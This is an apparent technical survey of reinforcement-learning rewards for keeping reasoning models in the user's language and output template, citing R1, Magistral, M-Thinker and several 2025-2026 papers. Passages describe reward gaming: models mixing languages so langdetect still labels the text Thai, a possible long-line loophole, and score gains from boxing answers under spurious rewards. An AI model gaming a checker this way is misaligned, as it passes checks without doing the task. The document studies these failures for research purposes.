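LaTeX commands such as "frac" and "implies" use Latin letters, as do the keywords of most programming languages, so a language detector that processed them would find English in a purely Korean solution. This is a good reason to remove formulas and code before running the detector. But the detector then can't check anything inside them, and in principle a model could put English sentences there.

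Technical vocabulary is harder to deal with. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* cites a Korean solution with English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Net Annual Profit", and a Chinese one that names Dijkstra's algorithm in Latin letters. Some models otherwise kept to the target language but still wrote 15 to 20 percent of their words in English, mostly because of habits like these. A word count lowers the reward for every such term, including those a native speaker would also leave in English. A whole-passage classifier is less likely to penalize these terms, but because it judges the text as a whole, it may also miss an entire English sentence.

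The word count in that paper identifies a word's language by its script, so Hangul counts as Korean, Cyrillic as Ukrainian and Latin letters as English. This works for the five languages in the study (Korean, Ukrainian, Chinese, Thai and Japanese) but wouldn't separate French from English or Ukrainian from Russian. Four of the six languages in Mistral's translations use the Latin alphabet, so Mistral needed a classifier that can distinguish languages with the same script.

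Word counts also depend on how a program splits text into words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces and punctuation counts a whole Chinese clause as one word and an English clause with the same meaning as eight or ten. This overstates the English share.

### Why the model must already use the language sometimes

If all eight outputs in a group are in English, none receives the bonus, so the bonus does not train the model toward the target language.

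Dobler and colleagues trained nine small models without a KL penalty. They rewarded reasoning in a non-English language only if the model used that language in at least 2.5 percent of its initial traces. At exactly 2.5 percent, a group of eight traces has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one in that language. They used 64 prompts per step, so about 12 groups per step would contain such a trace, which would earn the bonus only if it was also correct. The cutoff ruled out many combinations of model and language. The base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models reasoned in the prompt's language often enough to qualify, but SmolLM3 and most of the Qwen3 models with further training qualified only for Chinese.

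Using the right language often enough before training doesn't guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward modeled on Magistral's, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, on two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model at first answered 11 percent of French questions and 17 percent of Portuguese ones wholly in the right language, but after training it answered none that way in any of the five training languages. The 7-billion-parameter model reached at least 90 percent in four languages but 0 percent in Korean. Starting frequency can't fully explain the Korean result, since the model had started at 2.5 percent in Korean and only 2.2 percent in Thai, one of the four successful languages.

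With the M-Thinker reward, the smaller model wrote in the right language at least 98 percent of the time in all five languages. To see how the reward could have this effect, suppose the model answers a French question with six English outputs, four correct, and two French outputs, both wrong.

- With 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for language, the group's mean reward is 0.475. Each French output earns 0.1, which gives it an advantage of −0.88, so training makes French rarer.
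- Under the M-Thinker rule, every English output earns −1 and every French one 0. The French outputs have an advantage of +1.73, so French becomes more common even though both French answers are wrong.
- Under the R3S rule, the English outputs earn 0 and the French ones 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into the same +1.73.
- Under the LANG rule, all eight outputs earn 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

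A small bonus can therefore fail even if the model uses the target language fairly often, because its answers in that language are usually wrong. A bonus given only for correct answers has the same weakness, which is one reason for Dobler and colleagues to set a cutoff.

The 2.5 percent cutoff is a rule of thumb. The smaller model in the M-Thinker experiments originally answered 0.25 percent of Korean questions in Korean, and the M-Thinker reward raised this to 99 percent even when Zhang and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on target-language examples. However, they selected training questions that the model had answered correctly in the right language at least once in eight attempts, which gave the reward some Korean outputs to reinforce.

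Fan and colleagues create those first successes with hints. A stronger model writes a solution in the target language, and the training prompt includes the first part of it. At step $t$ of a schedule that lasts $T$ steps, the included fraction is

$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

so the model begins with the whole solution, has half of it midway, and finally has none. The hints stop earlier for languages in which the model already succeeds on enough questions. In a pilot study with hints that never faded, the model earned more reward during training than one without hints, but it did worse on tests, where there were no hints, and it often repeated itself.

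### How the habit carries over to other languages

If a model trains only on Bengali questions and earns a bonus for reasoning in Bengali, it could learn either to reason in the language of the question or to always reason in Bengali, because both habits earn the same reward.

Dobler and colleagues' models, when trained in one non-English language, learned partly to reason in that language and partly to match the language of the question. They reasoned in the training language in 94.9 percent of outputs when the question was also in it. When the question was in an untrained language, they used the training language 51.0 percent of the time, the language of the question 35.0 percent, and English 9.0 percent. Training on 11 languages at once removed the ambiguity, and those models consistently reasoned in the language of the question, including in Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which were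 not among the 11. Models rewarded for reasoning in English did so in about 90 percent of outputs for untrained languages, or 99 percent after multilingual training.

Mistral's researchers translated a tenth of the problems from English into six other languages and observed that the model could then reason in arbitrary languages. Training on seven languages helps to explain why a tenth was enough, because matching the language of the question is then the only simple strategy that always earns the bonus.

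Language consistency can still fail to carry over to languages in which a model is weak. After training on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, the smaller M-Thinker model answered in the right language for 99 percent of Spanish and Vietnamese questions but only 33 percent of Arabic ones. A second round of training on the same five languages reduced the Arabic figure to 11 percent. The larger model answered over 80 percent of Arabic questions in Arabic after both rounds.

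### Mixed text that passes as Thai

Zhang and colleagues measured these results with langdetect, the same program they had used for the reward. A model that had learned to get mixed-language text past langdetect would therefore also have scored well in the evaluation.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found this behavior when they applied the M-Thinker method to two Qwen3 base models. In one case, a model answered a Thai math question correctly, but its reasoning switched among Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. Even so, langdetect labeled the whole response Thai with a probability of 0.9999995. Thai has a distinctive script, which may be why a moderate amount of it outweighed the rest. M-Thinker's rule that only one language may appear didn't catch the mixing, because langdetect reported only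 Thai.

Wang and colleagues measured the percentage of responses that were correct and had at least a given share of their lines in the target language. When they raised the required share from 80 to 95 percent, M-Thinker's score fell from 38.2 to 22.9 percent. The score of a model trained with an ordinary 0.1 bonus, also based on a single label for the whole response, fell less, from 31.6 to 27.2 percent.

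Both methods used whole-response labels, so the coarse detector can't be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the alignment score, which rewards reasoning that reproduces the steps of an English solution. The model does this most easily in English or Chinese, with enough Thai added to pass langdetect. Their explanation is plausible, but M-Thinker also differs from the ordinary bonus in its −1 penalty, which makes passing the detector much more valuable. The comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

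### Measuring language line by line

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to label each line of the reasoning separately, after removing mathematical content:

$$\text{SLC} = \frac{\text{lines in the target language}}{\text{lines that contain words}}$$

Step-level language consistency (SLC) uses lines as approximate reasoning steps. A correct answer in the right format, without heavy repetition, earns a reward of 1.1 if its SLC reaches a threshold $\tau$ and 1 otherwise. A wrong answer that meets the same format and repetition conditions earns 0.1 regardless of language.

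The threshold rises during training. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on English solutions in which they have translated 30 percent of the lines, so that it starts out mixing languages. Reinforcement learning begins with $\tau$ at 10 percent. Every 40 steps, $\tau$ rises by 10 points, to a maximum of 95 percent, if at least 90 percent of the correct, well-formatted responses meet it. In the mixed Korean trace from the table, three of the four lines with words are Korean, so its SLC is 0.75 and it would earn the bonus until $\tau$ reached 80 percent. The schedule also addresses the starting-frequency problem, because the model only ever has to use slightly more of the target language than it already does.

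The researchers compared this method with the two whole-response methods in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. These are averages over the five languages on MMATH, a multilingual set of competition and textbook mathematics problems:

| | Qwen3-4B: lines in target language | Qwen3-4B: correct and at least 90% target-language lines | Qwen3-8B: lines in target language | Qwen3-8B: correct and at least 90% target-language lines |
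|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 0.1 bonus | 93.3% | 20.2% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker | 86.4% | 23.4% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Line-by-line, rising threshold | 97.5% | 32.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

The new method has the best combined results for both models, but not all of the gain comes from better measurement. On the larger model, the ordinary bonus kept slightly more lines in the target language, so the new method's advantage there was mainly in accuracy. The starting models also differed, because the other two methods began with fine-tuning on full target-language solutions from a stronger model. When Wang and colleagues kept the line-by-line measurement but replaced the rising threshold with a bonus of 0.1 × SLC, the model switched language quickly and did only slightly better than with the ordinary bonus, so much of the benefit seems to come from the gradual schedule. Their recipe also includes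 a light KL penalty.

Labeling by line creates a new loophole, since a model could put all its English in one very long line and keep the others in the target language. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the longest line in a French response averaged 223 tokens with their method, against 184 with the ordinary bonus. But langdetect labeled at least 96.7 percent of these longest lines as the target language, and DeepSeek-V3, used as a second check, found mixed languages in at most 1.6 percent of them.

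## What keeping the reasoning in one language costs in accuracy

Many language models solve problems more reliably in English than in Korean or Ukrainian, so a reward that keeps them from switching to English can lower their accuracy. The drop depends on how much better the model is in English and on how large that reward is relative to the reward for a correct answer.

### When switching to English pays

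Suppose a correct answer earns $a$, and reasoning in the user's language earns a bonus of $b$ whether or not the answer is right. The model answers correctly with probability $p_{\text{user}}$ if it reasons in the user's language and $p_{\text{Eng}}$ if it reasons in English. Its expected reward is $a\,p_{\text{user}} + b$ in the user's language and $a\,p_{\text{Eng}}$ in English, so switching pays when

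$$p_{\text{Eng}} - p_{\text{user}} > \frac{b}{a}$$

Magistral's recipe has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, so the break-even gap is about 11 percentage points. If a model solves a Korean problem half the time when reasoning in Korean, it would get a higher average reward by reasoning in English only if that raised its success rate above 61 percent.

The same ratio limits how much the bonus can lower accuracy. A policy that maximised Magistral's reward would switch to English on every question where doing so raised accuracy by more than 11 points. It would therefore lose at most 11 points on the questions where it stayed in Korean.

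DeepSeek's language reward for R1 adds up to 1 point, as much as a correct answer if that also earns 1. A model meant to reason in Korean could then never raise its expected reward by switching entirely to English, however bad it was in Korean. But the language reward falls in proportion to the number of foreign words, so a little mixing can still raise the total. Writing 3 percent of the words in English lowers the language reward by 0.03, so the expected total rises if accuracy improves by more than 3 percentage points.

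When only correct answers can earn a language bonus, the incentive to switch languages depends on the ratio between the model's accuracies in the two languages, not the gap. In Dobler and colleagues' setup, a correct and well-formatted answer earns a reward of 2 in the rewarded language and 1.5 in any other, so switching raises the expected reward once accuracy in the other language is more than a third higher. If the model is right 60 percent of the time in the rewarded language, its accuracy in the other language has to exceed 80 percent. At 15 percent, the threshold is only 20 percent, so the bonus does less to prevent switching when the model is weaker in the rewarded language.

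The rule applies to each question separately, and a model can learn to switch to English on some questions but not others. English probably helps most on problems that are hard but still within the model's ability, so the model is most likely to switch on those. The rule also assumes that training has already found the better option. In a real run the two accuracies keep changing, and a model that never samples English can't learn that English would increase its reward.

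### DeepSeek's and Mistral's own results

DeepSeek tested its language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward and stayed stable with it. The two versions did about equally well on a mathematics benchmark, but the version with the reward did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people prefer readable reasoning.

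This experiment is weak evidence that mixing languages helps models reason, though several later papers cite it as a sign of that. The mathematics score hardly changed, the coding score fell only slightly, and DeepSeek mentions no repeated runs. One would also expect only a small drop in accuracy from a model that is strong in both English and Chinese, the two languages R1-Zero had mixed.

Mistral's researchers write in *Magistral* that their language reward and translated problems kept the model in the user's language "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". They don't give a comparison with a run that lacked the reward. Their ablations vary the training domain, the batch size and the normalisation of advantages, but not the language bonus. They do report how the finished model scored on translations of AIME 2024, where it reasoned and answered in the language of the question:

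| English | Spanish | French | German | Italian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 63.7% |

The translated versions score 4.3 to 9.9 points lower than the English one, or one to three questions on a 30-question exam. Mistral's researchers suggest that constraining the reasoning language may be the cause, but they also note a roughly similar drop in the base model, which suggests the weakness was there before the reward. A fair test would give the model the same Russian questions and let it reason in English. All six gaps are smaller than the 11-point break-even, which is consistent with the model staying in the user's language. However, the break-even is for comparing two ways of reasoning about the same question, and these scores compare two versions of the question.

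### What happens without a language reward

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* studied training that rewarded only correctness. It used three small models: OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), which was trained mostly on English text, and two multilingual models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). The training problems were grade-school word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and redid any sentence that scored poorly on an automatic measure of translation quality. The researchers trained each model with GRPO in one language at a time.

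Before training, Llama solved 53.8 percent of the Ukrainian test problems and wrote about 83 percent of its words in Ukrainian. After training, it solved 70.9 percent, and the Ukrainian share had fallen to 0.3 percent. Both changes happened mostly between steps 100 and 250. In one example, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets a problem wrong, then solves it in English at step 200. The researchers use the term *cross-lingual collapse* for this rise in accuracy as the chain of thought reverts to the language that dominated pretraining.

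The table gives the results of all 15 runs on GSM8K. Each cell shows the gain in accuracy and then the share of words in the target language at the end.

| | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +34.3, 0.3% | +7.4, 94.1% | +1.3, 92.9% |
| Japanese | +45.4, 2.3% | +6.6, 96.4% | +7.5, 95.8% |
| Korean | +39.9, 14.3% | +14.5, 82.4% | +3.5, 94.3% |
| Thai | +27.2, 1.4% | +16.3, 84.1% | +31.7, 8.3% |
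| Ukrainian | +37.8, 0.3% | +17.1, 0.3% | +4.9, 99.3% |

The seven runs that collapsed each gained at least 17.1 points, while none of the eight that kept the target language gained more than 16.3. But a large gain doesn't require switching languages. The Thai Llama run gained almost as much as the Ukrainian run while writing 84 percent of its words in Thai.

The researchers attribute the amount of drift to how much text in each language the models saw in pretraining. The models drifted little in Chinese and Japanese, somewhat in Korean, and most in Thai and Ukrainian. This explanation holds only loosely, because Qwen collapsed in Thai but stayed almost entirely in Ukrainian, while Llama did the opposite. A model's ability in a given language seems to matter more than a general ranking of languages.

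Size alone didn't prevent the collapse in target-language use. After training on Chinese or Korean, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model produced under 1 percent of its words in the target language, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model stayed above 90 percent in both.

Much of the gain in the collapsed runs seems to come from applying English skills to questions in other languages. The researchers gave the larger OLMo model the same test problems in English and Chinese, before and after it trained on Chinese. Before training, it solved 46.4 percent of the problems in both languages and another 35.8 percent only in English. Afterward, it solved 79.7 percent in both and 9.9 percent only in English. Its total rose by about 7 points in English and about 34 in Chinese. It could probably already solve most of the newly solved Chinese problems in English.

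A model can still score lower on non-English questions after it switches entirely to reasoning in English. The collapsed Llama model reasoned in English on both Ukrainian questions and their English originals, but it scored 70.9 percent on the Ukrainian versions and 80.8 percent on the English ones. Part of the gap must therefore come from reading the question.

### Harder problems

Qwen kept its Korean when it trained on GSM8K alone. The researchers then added about 7,000 harder problems from a collection called SimpleRL-Zoo, also translated into Korean, and trained for the same 2,000 steps. They tested both versions on GSM8K and on Korean translations of MATH500, a more difficult set of 500 problems:

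| Training problems | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: Korean words | MATH500: correct | MATH500: Korean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1% | 94.0% | 27.1% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K and harder problems | 47.5% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 2.1% |

The model that switched to English did 4.4 points better on the easy test and 19.6 points better on the hard one. Some of this gain came from the harder problems, which gave the model better practice for MATH500, rather than from the change of language. A model fine-tuned on Korean solutions to the same combined set of problems kept 94.5 percent of its words in Korean and scored 30.9 percent on MATH500, compared with 46.7 percent for the model that switched to English. The difference shows roughly how much accuracy was lost on hard problems by staying in Korean, though it also includes the difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

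The break-even rule predicts this result. Without a language bonus, the threshold is zero, so training favors English if it has any reliable advantage. That advantage is larger on harder problems and easier to detect during training. Once the model had learned to reason in English on hard problems, it did so on easy ones too.

The drift carried over from mathematics to general-knowledge questions in Korean. On these, the model with the harder training wrote 23.4 percent of its words in Korean and scored 33.4 percent. The model trained on GSM8K alone wrote 71.6 percent in Korean and scored 31.5 percent. With a language reward, it wrote 75.2 percent in Korean and scored 31.0 percent. These accuracy differences are too small to mean much.

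### What it cost to keep Ukrainian

Besides the proportion reward, the threshold reward and the filter on mostly English outputs, the researchers tried other ways to prevent the Ukrainian collapse. They made sampling less random, either by lowering the temperature (which makes likely tokens even more likely) or by restricting each choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 80 or 60 percent of the probability. The model then produces fewer English solutions for training to reinforce. They also trained on several languages at once.

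| Training of Llama 3.2 (3B) | GSM8K in Ukrainian: correct | GSM8K: Ukrainian words | MATH500 in Ukrainian: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% |
| Proportion reward | 62.5% | 81.6% | |
| Threshold reward | 62.1% | 85.0% | |
| Discarding mostly English outputs | 63.8% | 88.0% | |
| Temperature 0.8 instead of 1 | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| Top 80% of probability | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% |
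| Top 60% of probability | 63.5% | 80.6% | 36.1% |
| Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% |

The two language rewards lowered accuracy by 8.4 and 8.8 points, about half of what the model had gained from training. On MATH500, the other methods that preserved Ukrainian lowered accuracy by between 10 and 14 points.

The run with less random sampling, at temperature 0.8, kept nearly the same share of Ukrainian as the run with the proportion reward and scored 3.1 points higher. That difference may be due to chance, but the results in the table don't support the researchers' conclusion that a language reward works better than less random sampling.

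GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a difference between two scores in this range a standard error of about 1.8 points. The drop from 70.9 to 62.5 percent is well beyond that. But training also adds randomness, and the researchers report one result for each setting. A 2026 study of training in Greek, which found no collapse even without a language reward, reported a range of 7.7 points between random seeds. The drop here is only slightly larger, so a single comparison is barely convincing.

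The table as a whole is better evidence. All seven runs that preserved Ukrainian scored between 62.1 and 65.6 percent, and the two that collapsed scored 70.9 and 72.1. If the language of the reasoning made no difference, the two collapsed runs would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places out of nine. Some of the methods could have lowered accuracy in other ways, for example because less random sampling explores fewer solutions. But it would be odd for such different methods to lose nearly the same amount of accuracy for unrelated reasons.

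Both rewards had a weight of 0.5, so switching to English would increase the total reward only if it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On average, English raised it by about 8. A language bonus the size of Magistral's would have let the model switch on the questions where English helped most. That would probably have recovered some accuracy and lost some consistency, but the researchers tried only one weight.

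### Whether mixing itself helps

A model that switches from Ukrainian to English moves to a language in which it reasons better. But researchers disagree about whether mixing two languages helps when the model reasons well in both.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model fluent in English and Chinese. When they gave it the MATH500 problems in Chinese, 77.4 percent of its answers mixed the two languages, with an average of about seven switches per problem. When the problems were in English, only 0.6 percent did. Many of the switches were brief, such as using the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence. The Chinese equivalents are more ambiguous and take two tokens instead of one.

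Li and colleagues tested whether language switching mattered by blocking all English words during generation, which forced the model to reason in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the Chinese MATH500 problems (p = 0.0017 in a paired test) but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers suggest that the model is better at the exam questions in Chinese, because most of those it was trained on were in Chinese, but still tends to switch to English.

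They then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether a language switch would help. Blocking the switches it classified as harmful and forcing those it classified as helpful raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across five random splits of the data. Both gains support their view that well-chosen switches help, but the gains are small relative to their variation across splits.

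The 5.6-point loss is probably larger than the loss a language reward would cause. Blocking English forces the model to finish sentences in Chinese that it never learned to finish in Chinese, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may hurt performance. A model trained with a language reward has thousands of steps to learn the Chinese phrasing. Li and colleagues also tested the restriction on only one model.

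Even so, their figures show why a language reward may not eliminate mixing. Only 4.3 percent of the tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese problems were in another language. Under a reward like R1's, that much mixing would lower the reward by about 0.043, while a 5.6-point gain in accuracy would raise it by 0.056, so mixing would slightly increase the total. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with such a reward, still mixed languages in 27.1 percent of its answers to the Chinese problems, but only 0.4 percent of its tokens were in another language.

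Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, cite contrary evidence from an earlier study, *Logic-RL*, which found that answers in a single language were more accurate on logic puzzles. Li and colleagues object that this finding rests on one dataset and a smaller model. Models also mix languages more on harder questions, as both groups observe, so mixed answers would be less accurate on average even if mixing did no harm.

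Comparing answers to the same question avoids this problem. Li and colleagues did this at several stages of one small model's training and found that mixed-language answers scored higher than single-language ones within the same group. GRPO therefore made mixing more common as training went on.

Wang, Lange and colleagues restricted the script in which a model could reason, but not the script of its final answer. They tested three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, using puzzles in six languages about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, reasoning in Latin or Chinese characters gave much better results than reasoning in the native script. Restricting reasoning to Latin script on Hindi questions raised accuracy by 44 to 115 percent relative to unrestricted reasoning. For English, French and Chinese questions,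 restricting reasoning to the native script made little difference, but requiring Chinese characters for English and French, or Latin script for Chinese, lowered accuracy.

They also let the models use Latin and Chinese characters together, and this did no better than one of the two scripts alone. For these puzzles, the benefit therefore seems to come from using a strong language rather than from combining two. This fits with DeepSeek's finding that its reward reduced the accuracy of R1's smaller relative only slightly, since English and Chinese are both strong languages for that model. Script only approximates language, though, because a restriction to Latin characters allows both French and English.

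A further possibility is that variety between answers helps training even if each answer stays in one language. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, changed GRPO so that each group of five answers contained one in a language of the model's choice and four in randomly assigned languages. The reward covered correctness and format but not language. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on the same multilingual questions, with every answer in English, and averaged the results over four benchmarks:

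| | English questions: English-only answers | English questions: varied languages | All languages: English-only answers | All languages: varied languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 70.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 48.6% | 36.8% | 38.5% |

The varied groups did better in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 3.8 points. Some of the benchmarks are small, and one has only 125 questions per language, so a 3-point difference there is about four questions. If the effect is real, rewarding a model for matching the user's language has a hidden drawback, because it discourages variety the model could learn from. A rule that only required each answer to stay in one language, whichever it was, would avoid this drawback, but it would also let a model answer every Ukrainian question in English.

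### English and native-language rewards compared

Dobler and colleagues measured the cost most directly, by training models in pairs. The two models in each pair trained on the same non-English problems, but one earned a bonus for reasoning in English and the other earned an equal bonus for reasoning in the language of the problem. This isolates the effect of the choice of language better than comparing a model that receives a language reward with one that doesn't.

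On questions in the training language, reasoning in English was more accurate by 2.8 points on average, with a range of 1.3 to 4.1 across models. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These averages leave out eight of 50 pairs, in which one of the models didn't reason in the language it was rewarded for using. Including them lowers the mean to 2.4, as expected, since both models in such a pair reason in the same language.

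In runs where the English bonus failed to change the language of the reasoning, the model performed about as well as its native-language counterpart. The advantage therefore seems to come from reasoning in English rather than from some other effect of the bonus.

Dobler and colleagues note that their gap is smaller than those in earlier studies, some of which found losses of 10 points or more when they forced a model to reason in another language. Those studies did little or no training in the forced language, while Dobler and colleagues trained for 500 steps. This supports the idea that training recovers much of the accuracy lost to a sudden restriction, and gives another reason to treat Li and colleagues' 5.6 points as a high estimate for strong languages.

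The choice of training tasks may also matter. They were computer-generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and graphs, which probably depend less on language skill than the long word problems of GSM8K. The difficulty also adjusted to each model's success rate, so a model that was weak in Telugu trained on easier Telugu problems instead of failing at hard ones.

Some losses were large but don't show in the averages. With the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, English reasoning had a double-digit advantage on easy mathematics for several training languages, including Spanish, Thai and Swahili. After training on Swahili with the native-language reward, this model was worse at easy mathematics, averaged over all the test languages, than before training. The 4-billion-parameter version also got worse after training on Bengali with that reward. With the English reward,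 both improved substantially. The pattern was erratic, however, because the smaller model had no such decline with Bengali, nor the larger one with Swahili.

Each of these configurations ran only once, so the individual results are hard to interpret. If the scores of single runs had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.2. For the mean difference over 42 independent pairs, it would be only about 0.65, so an overall advantage of 2.8 points would be very unlikely to be chance. But for a single model's mean difference over eight or nine languages, it would be about 1.5, so an advantage of 1.3 points for one model could easily be noise. Most differences of a few points in one language could easily be noise too, including the slight coding loss that DeepSeek reported.

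Overall, keeping the reasoning in one language lowered accuracy slightly in these experiments, and least for languages in which the model already reasoned well. The comparison covers five of the nine models, largely because the other four seldom reasoned in most of the non-English languages before training. Those four would probably lose the most accuracy. The Ukrainian results, with losses of 5 to 9 points on grade-school problems and 10 to 14 on harder ones, are likely to be a better guide for a small model that performs much better in some languages than in others.

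## Rewards for following an output template

A format reward requires much less than a language reward, typically a pair of tags around the reasoning and a final answer in a set place. But a strict format reward can keep a weak model from learning to solve problems. And a model that has only learned where to write its answers can seem to have improved at reasoning.

### Adding the format reward or using it as a gate

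A template lets a program find the answer in a model's output. A mathematics checker may have to pick one number out of pages of working, so developers usually ask the model to put that number inside LaTeX's `\boxed` command, which a program can search for. The template also separates the reasoning from the answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the tags that mark the reasoning were meant to make it easier to interpret and analyze. The separation also let DeepSeek score helpfulness on the final summary alone later in R1's training.

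DeepSeek weighted R1-Zero's two rewards equally and added them, so following the template earned as much reward as solving the problem. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) keeps a separate format reward of 1 or 0. But for open-ended questions, it replaces the checker with a reward model that scores answers from −5 to 5, so the template counts for relatively less.

*Magistral*'s template requires a response to begin with the opening reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of these tags. A mathematical answer must be in a box, and an answer to a programming problem must include a labeled code block. A response that breaks any of these rules scores 0 and receives no further grading. One that follows them all earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9.

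Suppose a model samples four outputs for a mathematics question. Two follow the template, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The other two never close the reasoning tag, but they do put an answer in a box, and again one is right and one is wrong. Counting a correct answer as 1 point in R1-Zero's sum, the rewards and advantages are:

| Output | Sum: reward | Sum: advantage | Gate: reward | Gate: advantage |
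|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template followed, correct | 2 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.72 |
| Template followed, wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.42 |
| Tag missing, correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Tag missing, wrong | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.65 |

(Both columns of advantages divide by the group's standard deviation. Mistral's batch-wide division changes the sizes but not the signs.)

Under the sum, the correct answer with the missing tag and the wrong answer that follows the template both have an advantage of 0. Under the gate, the correct answer has the lower advantage, so training discourages it more than the wrong answer.

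Both rewards are highest for the same policy, one that always follows the template and is as accurate as possible. They differ in what they reinforce before training reaches that policy, which matters most for a model that rarely follows the template at first.

### Weak base models and strict templates

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, with a reward for correctness alone. They also trained two of the models with a stricter version of the reward, which gave −1 to any response that broke the required format. With the stricter reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training it lost accuracy and its chains of thought became much shorter.

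Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty punishes correct attempts by models that can't yet follow the format. Suppose a weak model samples three correct answers without a box and one wrong answer in a box. If the checker can find answers outside a box, a correctness reward gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. With the penalty, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0 (assuming a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0), so the signs reverse and training favors the wrong answer. Under R1-Zero's sum, all four would earn 1 point and the model would learn nothing from the group. Magistral's gate also reverses the signs, but the rewards differ by only 0.1, and Mistral's batch-wide division keeps that difference small.

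This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which rarely broke the format early on. Why Qwen got worse is unclear, and the evidence is only one comparison per model.

Open-Reasoner-Zero used no separate format reward, but its correctness reward still acted as a format gate. The checker graded only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scored 0. The Qwen2.5 models nevertheless learned the format quickly. The prompt described the template and supplied the opening reasoning tag, and the base models already followed the template with high probability.

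Hu and colleagues also sampled 64 answers per question, while Zeng and colleagues sampled 8. If a model follows the template 5 percent of the time, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 64 answers does, compared with 34 percent for 8 answers. Hu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that more complicated rewards were unnecessary, and they worried that a model could exploit such rewards.

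A separate format reward therefore seems to add little when the model already follows the template often, and a strict one does the most harm when the model rarely follows it. Supervised fine-tuning could teach the template first, but it can also lower final accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on short solutions before reinforcement learning, it started out more accurate but ended up less accurate than the same model trained directly from its base version.

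### Higher scores without better answers

If a checker looks for answers only in a box, a model can raise its score by boxing answers it already gets right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response that contained a box, whatever was in it. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 points it gained when rewarded for correct answers instead.

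Parsing can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards raised accuracy by even more, 21.4 points, and they favor neither boxed answers nor correct ones. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of a computer program. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses that reasoned this way rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose along with it.

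Other researchers dispute the clipping account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes two rival explanations, that stronger models benefit more from random rewards and that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. The review describes the question as open.

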